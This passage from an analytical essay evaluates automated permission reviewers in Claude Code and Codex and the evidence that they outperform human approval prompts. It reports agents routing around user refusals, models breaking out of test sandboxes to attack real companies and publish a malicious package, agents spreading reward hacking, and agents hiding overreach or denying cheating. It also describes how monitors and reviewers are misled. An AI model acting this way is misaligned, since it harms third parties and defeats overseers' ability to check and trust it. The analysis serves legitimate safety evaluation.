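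A few commands still prompt the user for approval, such as one that would delete their entire home folder. In a terminal, Claude Code asks about these even in auto mode and refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes, for example because they have walked away. An inattentive user can still approve the command by reflex.

An agent told to look for another way may choose one that the refusal was also meant to rule out. This can also happen when a person does the refusing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had turned down several requests from Codex. It then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. The researchers suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who denies access to a password file may mean only that file,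 or may mean that the agent should not use the password at all.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review reviews fewer actions, because it runs only when Codex asks to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues break down 10,000 actions, 720 of which led to such requests. With approval prompts, each request would have interrupted a user. Auto-review refused seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

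| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Information given to the reviewer | User's messages, agent's commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, commands and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops work on the request after three in a row or ten of the last 50 |
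| How it starts | On by default in interactive sessions | User or administrator turns it on |

The companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. OpenAI gives its reviewer the results of earlier commands and read-only access to look things up. In the "cancel my job" case, it could list the jobs and perhaps find out who owned the one the agent picked. But the reviewer would also read any instructions an attacker had planted in the command results. Anthropic avoids that risk by withholding the results from its reviewer, which therefore can't check who owns the job.

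When Auto-review refuses an action, the user can select it from a list and approve it for a single retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account. It can still refuse if OpenAI's policy or the employer's does not let users override that kind of block, whereas under the old prompt the user's approval was final.

OpenAI acknowledges that its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never examines what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still overwrite a day's work in the project folder. Trębacz and colleagues add that the method does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

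OpenAI presented Auto-review in April as "a safer default", and by then it accounted for most internal use of Codex's desktop app. But OpenAI's documentation describes it as opt-in for customers. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has replaced the approval prompt by default.

### From preview to default in under five months

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, at first only for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that Max subscribers got it on 16 April, and Anthropic added the Pro plan in the week of 18 May.

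Many companies use Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In early June, Anthropic made auto mode available on these services to users who set a special variable. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) reported that a version released on 10 July removed that step. This was the closest thing to a general release, but users still had to choose auto mode.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had announced the switch a week earlier and stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's work the same day. Enterprise customers and cloud users kept the old default for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. Individual subscribers, who have no administrator, got the new default first.

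By 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default since version 2.1.283. The official documentation confirms that, from this version, the default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and cloud service. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would start using the same approach the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

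Sessions still start in Manual if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if auto mode doesn't support the model. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start in Manual, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has set up another way to give it.

### Who gained a check and who lost one

Jeroen Vonk, a developer, had moved all his work to auto mode by June, knowing what he was turning on. He saw the August change differently, pointing out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it" (Vonk, 2026).

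The new default applies only if the user has neither selected a mode at launch nor saved one in Claude Code's settings. Developers who start every session with the "dangerously skip permissions" option therefore still skip permission checks. Those who have saved that choice also keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch to auto mode. The quarter of sessions that began with no checks were an important part of the case for changing the default, but the change doesn't directly affect them.

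Auto mode most clearly helps users who had kept the default Manual mode but written a broad rule allowing Python. That rule let every Python command run unseen in Manual, whereas auto mode sends those commands to the reviewer. Users who had been approving everything without reading it also gain a check they effectively lacked.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who read each request carefully, since they would be replacing their own judgement with a model that sometimes makes mistakes. It described the mode as meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. By August, auto mode was the default for everyone on three plans. Anthropic had also changed its argument, and now compared the reviewing model with a typical user clicking through prompts. It reported that in its tests the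 model did at least as well on every measure. A careful user can return to Manual with a keystroke, or save it as their own default, but would first have to know there is a reason to switch.

Anthropic also relaxed its advice about where to use auto mode. When it launched the preview, it recommended isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. The later guide to permission modes lists the isolation needed as "None" and describes a sandbox or container as extra protection.

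In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The reviewer blocks production deployments by default, which should catch many of these changes. For the rest, the user has to recognise in advance that a task is high-stakes and switch modes, because a routine prompt no longer interrupts the work.

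Auto mode changes the agent's behaviour as well as the check on it. Anthropic notes that it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If a user types "clean up old branches", Claude may therefore be less likely to ask whether they mean the local ones before it proposes a command. OpenAI can describe Auto-review as only a change of reviewer, but that description doesn't quite fit auto mode.

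Both companies wanted agents to run longer without human supervision. Anthropic reported that Team and Enterprise customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though these customers had chosen to use it and may have been more productive anyway. What an agent can access matters more when it has less supervision. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) warns that a scheduled task can run with every credential the user has connected, while a model rather than a person approves its actions.

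## How strong the evidence for replacing the prompt is

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The claim that auto mode does at least as well as a typical user depends mainly on one experiment, in which people and the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

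The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

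If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the reviewer alone, and requiring the tester's approval would bring back all the prompts.

Testers also helped least with the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. But a more careful person who refused half of the 116 would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%.

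### Whether the testers behaved like developers at work

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. We can be less sure that the testers behaved as developers do on their own projects. A developer who approves the wrong deletion may lose a week's work, but the testers had none of their own code at risk. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because nothing in the test environment seemed worth protecting.

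Early laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem, and made people look more careless than Akhawe and Felt later found them to be in ordinary use. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, which would make 13.6% too high. The browser results suggest that the low stakes had more effect, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. The comparison is fair if the study planted commands at random points. If the timing depended on how fast a tester worked, the later group would contain more people who had been clicking quickly all along. Anthropic doesn't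 report how it chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because testers missed 83% of the commands early in the session. Some may not have been reading, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared. Clearer prompts could help those who didn't understand, as they did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The result is therefore good evidence against the prompt the testers saw, but weaker evidence against asking people in general.

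The planted commands may also have made the reviewer look better than it is. The study changed only the text of a prompt, so the dangerous command did not come from the agent's own work. Real overreach usually does, which makes it look more reasonable to a reviewer trying to judge what the user wanted.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

The experiment did not measure false alarms, so the 89% means little on its own. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. But if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with these rates raises between four and five false alarms for every dangerous action it stops.

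Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the March results because the agent had attempted these actions while trying to help someone. The set has two weaknesses:

- It includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any danger that nobody noticed. It also shows that some employees were still catching overreach at the prompt.
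- Anthropic tuned the fast filter and compared reviewer designs on the same cases, so the reviewer may do worse on new ones.

Synthetic cases seem to be easier to catch. The same reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% covers only injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that when the reviewer let such cases through, it was mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with the rating.

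OpenAI's reviewer also caught 96.1% of the hard cases in MonitoringBench, a collection of recorded agent sessions. A session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. This scoring is generous, because refusing a harmless step in a dangerous session also counts as a success.

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the reviewer would needlessly block requests by testing it on ones that OpenAI staff had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. But this test counts every staff approval as correct, although the researchers themselves argue that people approve commands they don't understand. If some of those requests were dangerous, a reviewer that rejected them would have scored lower despite being better.

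In one test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught.

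Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but those include the ones Anthropic had used to make the improvements. If the reviewer had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, it would now miss nearly 8% of them. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. It doesn't say whether the stronger reviewer blocks more harmless actions.

These tests are useful for improving a reviewer, but they can't show that it beats a prompt, because no people judged the same cases.

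### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

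Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic reports that manual approval did worse at every severity level. This is the only evidence here based on damage in real work rather than refused commands, but several factors besides the reviewer could have caused the gap.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally dangerous. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions, including the 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command can also trigger a flag, the 63 harmful ones make up 2.4%.

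Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic was then recommending it for isolated environments, where serious harm is less likely, so the comparison may overstate its benefit. But people may also have used it for long tasks that gave the agent more chances to go wrong, which would make the comparison understate its benefit.

Many users had written standing rules, so not every command in a manual session went to the user, and some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone approving them. The comparison may fairly show how people used each mode, but it doesn't isolate the difference between a person's judgement and a model's. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or any human check of the model's scores.

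### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure resistance to prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, in which a successful attack could leak sensitive data or commit fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode.

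Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

But ten runs of the same attack on the same model are not fully independent, because a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would provide only 72 pieces of evidence, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The right figure for a new attack of this type probably lies between the two bounds.

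The difference matters because an attacker can place one malicious page where many agents will read it, much like trying one password on many accounts in password spraying. If 1,000 agents read the page, the attack would succeed against about four of them at a success rate of 0.4%, and about 40 at a rate of 4%.

The test also provides little evidence about the reviewer itself. The models resisted almost every attack even with the permission checks bypassed. On average, only 0.09% succeeded, which would be two out of 2,160 if all three models faced every attempt. Even if the reviewer had made no difference, both successes would have occurred in the runs without it about one time in four.

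The Codex results are a clearer sign of what these protections can do. When Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded in Full Access mode, compared with 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to Auto-review alone. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

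Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the current one. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside report by Rehberger on 26 August described injections that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs. This result is compatible with both bounds because they apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test.

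The software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent evidence the day after Anthropic's announcement. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a malicious command that looks routine, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

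### Harm that the command does not reveal

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested tasks similar to Willison's example, in which the harm is hidden inside a tool the agent runs. They describe a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project the command deletes only the temporary files, but in another it also deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, and neither can a person reading a prompt.

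In 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the agent caused harm in 71.6% of cases with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode. In a broader set of 682 tasks, with dangers such as leaked credentials and deleted data, the rates were 19.7% and 14.8%.

Wu and colleagues measured these small gains with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, not with the Claude models in the product that Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also used a different program to operate the agent, which could account for part of the gap.

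The researchers' own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the earlier state. When the researchers added this check to Claude Code with the same two models, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden dangers and 10.0% on the broader set. The system can undo changes only inside the copy, so the researchers disabled network access during the tests.

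Much of the improvement came from giving the reviewer better evidence. Wu and colleagues' reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones when it had no report of what changed, and 1.0% when it had one. The same information might help people too, though the researchers did not test this. A developer who sees that a build command will delete the source folder has a much better reason to refuse than one who sees only the command.

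### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far higher miss rates in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. To test auto mode, they wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old branches and files. The requests range from naming an exact target ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to hinting that some old jobs "could use attention". An answer key lists what the agent may change. In each case, similar items nearby belong to somebody else or serve another purpose.

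The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the answer key allowed. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. Ji and colleagues stress that this rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their own requests to be ambiguous.

Fifty-one of the missed actions never reached the reviewer because they were file edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for managing jobs or stored files was unavailable, the agent sometimes instead edited the file that recorded them. Being able to undo such an edit is less reassuring when the file controls a running system. Claude Code's old default would have required approval for each edit, so for these edits the change removed a check without replacing it.

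The reviewer also did badly on the actions it checked. It blocked 27 of 91 dangerous actions (30%) and 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%), so a block was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. The agent safely finished 29.7% of tasks without permission checks and only 32.8% with auto mode.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a similar agent called Qwen Code. The reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions respectively. One reason is that 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

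In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approved. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and put the same actions to the reviewers again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
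|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's baseline is higher than the original 54% because its reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On three occasions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger model. Claude Code missed only one action, but this was because the model refused every request that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

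Some mistakes remained even when the user had stated the limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Nearly all of these approvals came with the explanation that the action was small, limited or reversible. A user who has said which files the agent may delete would probably not accept that as a reason for deleting others.

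These results partly favour asking the user. In the deletion task, only the user knew the missing rule, so even a better reviewer could only have guessed it. A prompt that named the colleague's files would have given an attentive user what they needed to decide. But when Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated at the start, none of the agents proposed an action outside them. Asking one question before the work begins might therefore replace many prompts during it, which would be less tiring for the user. Auto mode, however, nudges Claude to carry on without asking clarifying questions.

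The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but real users will forget some limits. Neither study tested whether people would have refused the actions the reviewers let through.

### Studies in which people refused more often

One experiment seems to favour the prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and payments. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People prompted to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with an automated reviewer.

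That difference doesn't compare people with a model, because people made the decisions that mattered in both groups. Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or send it to the user, and it sent the user all seven cases of overreach. People in one group decided after seeing 18 requests, and people in the other after ten.

Yan reports no direct test of the gap between these groups. There were 142 refusals in 238 decisions with individual approval and 166 in 308 with the reviewer. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the difference of about six percentage points has a margin of error of about eight. Each person made seven decisions, so the true margin is probably wider. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either arrangement blocks more overreach.

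The study is also a poor test of approval fatigue. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and 39% of the actions were overreach, so they had neither the time to tire nor much reason to assume that the next request would be harmless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a developer would have to answer about 700 to meet seven dangerous ones. If fewer requests had sharpened people's attention, the group with the reviewer should have blocked more. It did not, but 18 requests may be too few for the effect to appear.

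The experiment is more useful for measuring what people do while they are still fresh. Participants blocked more than half of the overreach when the requests described actions in plain language. Many also approved actions because they liked the idea. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

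Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yet they felt no less in control than the other groups. Similarly, most people with expiring passwords believed that expiry protected them.

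Human supervision also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of websites that manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. The researchers compared people using the sites themselves with people supervising an agent. The supervisors avoided the manipulation more often in ten of 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often succeeded by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected.

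People supervising the agent, though, focused on what it had selected and overlooked other options on the page, and many struggled to follow its plan and actions at the same time. The tasks were also short, and people paid close attention. The results show that people can catch an agent's mistakes under good conditions, but not that they will keep doing so through dozens of prompts a day.

For someone who approves nearly everything, the reviewer is very probably an improvement, even if the testers were much less careful than real developers. The evidence is much weaker for someone who reads each request and knows which files, jobs and accounts the agent should leave alone, because Anthropic compared averages, which can't show how that person would have done.

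### How the evidence compares with the password studies

Anthropic's experiment is stronger than the password research in one respect, because it tested the old safeguard and its replacement on the same dangerous commands. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. The comparison of flagged sessions also tried to count serious harm in real use, whereas none of the main password studies counted break-ins.

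The password researchers studied passwords that students in North Carolina and RockYou users had chosen for accounts they really used, so an experimental setting could not have made the users careless. The researchers could also attack the same passwords repeatedly without asking anyone to do anything. Testing whether people would catch dangerous commands is harder, because such commands are rare in ordinary work and researchers usually have to plant them.

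The password researchers were also independent of the people who set the rules. The RockYou list was public, so others could repeat the work of Weir and colleagues. By contrast, Anthropic sells the agent and ran or commissioned the tester study, the Apollo pilot and the injection test. Its announcement gives totals for the tester study but not the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous the commands were or try them on developers in a more realistic setting.

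Because Ji and colleagues published the requests and answer key for AmPermBench, Yang and colleagues could run the test again seven months later. They confirmed that reviewers missed most of the out-of-scope actions, but also found that users had never stated most of the rules those actions broke. The misses had looked like poor judgement but were largely due to a lack of information, which has a different remedy. The 13.6% catch rate for people might also have more than one explanation, but other researchers would need the planted commands to find out.

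## Safeguards that usage data cannot test

Some safeguards for AI agents exist to stop events that are very rare or may never have happened, so a record without incidents is little evidence of whether they work. Password composition rules, by contrast, could be tested with usage data. Millions of people chose weak passwords, so one stolen database was enough to show that the rules were failing. Permission prompts also produce plenty of data, because developers answer them all day.

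### Harm too rare to count

Suppose that one session in a million ends in disaster, such as an agent deleting a company's customer records along with every backup. The chance that n sessions pass without a disaster is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| Sessions | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |

By the same reasoning as for the 720 failed injection attempts, a company needs about three million sessions without a disaster to say with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below one in a million. To compare two safeguards, it would need about 24 million sessions with each for an 80% chance of detecting that the new one had doubled the rate to two in a million.

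These figures assume that somebody notices every disaster. If people notice only one in ten, the three million becomes 30 million. Public complaints can't correct for this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI model rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions those users ran in total, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

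Average harm can also fall while the worst case grows. For example, under approval prompts, 1,000 sessions in every million might end in a $200 repair, an average cost of 20 cents a session. A reviewer might cut these repairs to 200, but if developers then leave agents running overnight with wider access, one session in a million might end in a $100,000 loss. The average cost would drop to 14 cents, while the largest loss would be 500 times what it was. A trial of 100,000 sessions would probably miss the large loss, giving an average of four cents.

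The best reply is that the permission prompt has never passed this test either. Nobody has shown that it keeps disasters below one in a million, and the paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's vendor planted. Planting commands also avoids waiting for millions of sessions, because researchers can measure how often a check stops a danger without knowing how often the danger arises. This works for dangers that researchers can think of and imitate. Three million sessions is also not many for a popular product, but its users will already have taken the risk by the time it has run them.

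### One reviewer for millions of users

Suppose an attacker gets the same dangerous command in front of 1,000 developers. If each independently has the same 13.6% chance of refusing it as the testers, about 864 approve it and 136 refuse. Some of the 136 will probably warn their colleagues. Even in a team of 20, there is a 95% chance that at least one person refuses.

If a single reviewer with an 89% catch rate instead decides for all 1,000 agents, and always gives the same answer to the same command, there is an 89% chance that none of them runs the command and an 11% chance that they all do. If they all run it, nobody has refused, so there is no warning before the damage. The reviewer is much better on average, with 110 expected failures instead of 864, but it can fail for all 1,000 agents at once, which has practically no chance of happening when 1,000 people decide independently.

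Neither real reviewers nor real people fit this description exactly. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't always give the same answer about the same action, so it would probably stop some copies of a command and pass others. People often make the same mistakes as each other. Millions chose the same few passwords, and a command that looks harmless to one developer will look harmless to many. The testers approved nearly all the commands that auto mode let through.

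Anthropic can also strengthen a shared reviewer for every user at once, as it did after Apollo Research's tests, whereas it could not retrain a million developers as fast. How much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices that the reviewer is failing.

Agents can also pass bad behaviour to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments measured reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

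Cheating on a test is less serious than deleting someone's data, and unlike many coding agents, these agents shared a record of each other's work. But if other agents can read an attempt that a reviewer blocked, blocking it may not solve the problem. Estimates that treat each agent as a separate case would then be too optimistic.

### Four break-ins during tests

Safeguards can also fail together if they all depend on the same assumption. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A fuller assessment, which Anthropic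 published in September, added a fourth case from January.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, downloaded its user data and deleted records.
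- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
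- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and could not.

The rest of the arrangement was acceptable because the machines supposedly had no internet access. Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it ships to customers, a practice it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. Neither choice could have hurt an outsider if the machines had really been offline.

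Until July, there were no known incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search then missed the records of some other tests that had internet access, including those of the January case. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Checking every route to the internet before the exercises began would have exposed the fault without any incident data.

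In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had "arguably reasonably" assumed that what they found was a simulation. By September, it had changed its view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real.

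The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often, in around 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route. So when the test's first safeguard failed, the model was not a dependable second one.

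Reminders also became less effective after a few steps. When the researchers inserted a message limiting the task to named systems, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. This suggests being cautious about relying on limits that a user states once at the start, although such limits worked well in Yang and colleagues' much shorter tasks.

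Anthropic then tested whether auto mode would have stopped the attacks. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic thinks would have been enough to prevent the harm. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions. One likely reason is that the reviewer is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and it would have mistaken this attack for an ordinary exercise, as everyone else had.

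Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But coding agents also depend on unchecked assumptions. Auto mode, for example, depends on the developer being able to undo any edit inside the project folder. That may not be possible when a file there controls running jobs, as in Ji and colleagues' tests. An organisation can check for such files in an afternoon, before it has any record of harm.

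### A model that hides its intent

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could word its request to leave the sandbox so that it looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend adding other safeguards, including a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

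Such a monitor might run for a year and find nothing, either because there was no scheming or because the monitor missed it. The model might also have behaved well because it knew about the monitor, so removing the monitor would remove its reason to behave well. Usage data looks the same in all three cases. Password rotation did not have this problem, because users who edited their old passwords were not trying to make the rule look effective.

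Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that a model pursuing its own goal was something "we don't currently see" in practice, though it checks every model it releases for this. In the September assessment, Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents, and no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

But a model can mislead a monitor unintentionally. Anthropic ran the record of the PyPI attack through a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions, and it flagged only about 1% of the steps. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the steps. This result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode reviewer. It is also evidence against relying on a reasoning monitor alone to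 catch what a reviewer misses.

Models also conceal things in pursuit of the tasks people give them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overreached and took steps to avoid detection. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute cautioned that this need not mean a human-like intention to deceive, but the practical problem is much the same for someone relying on an agent's own account of its work.

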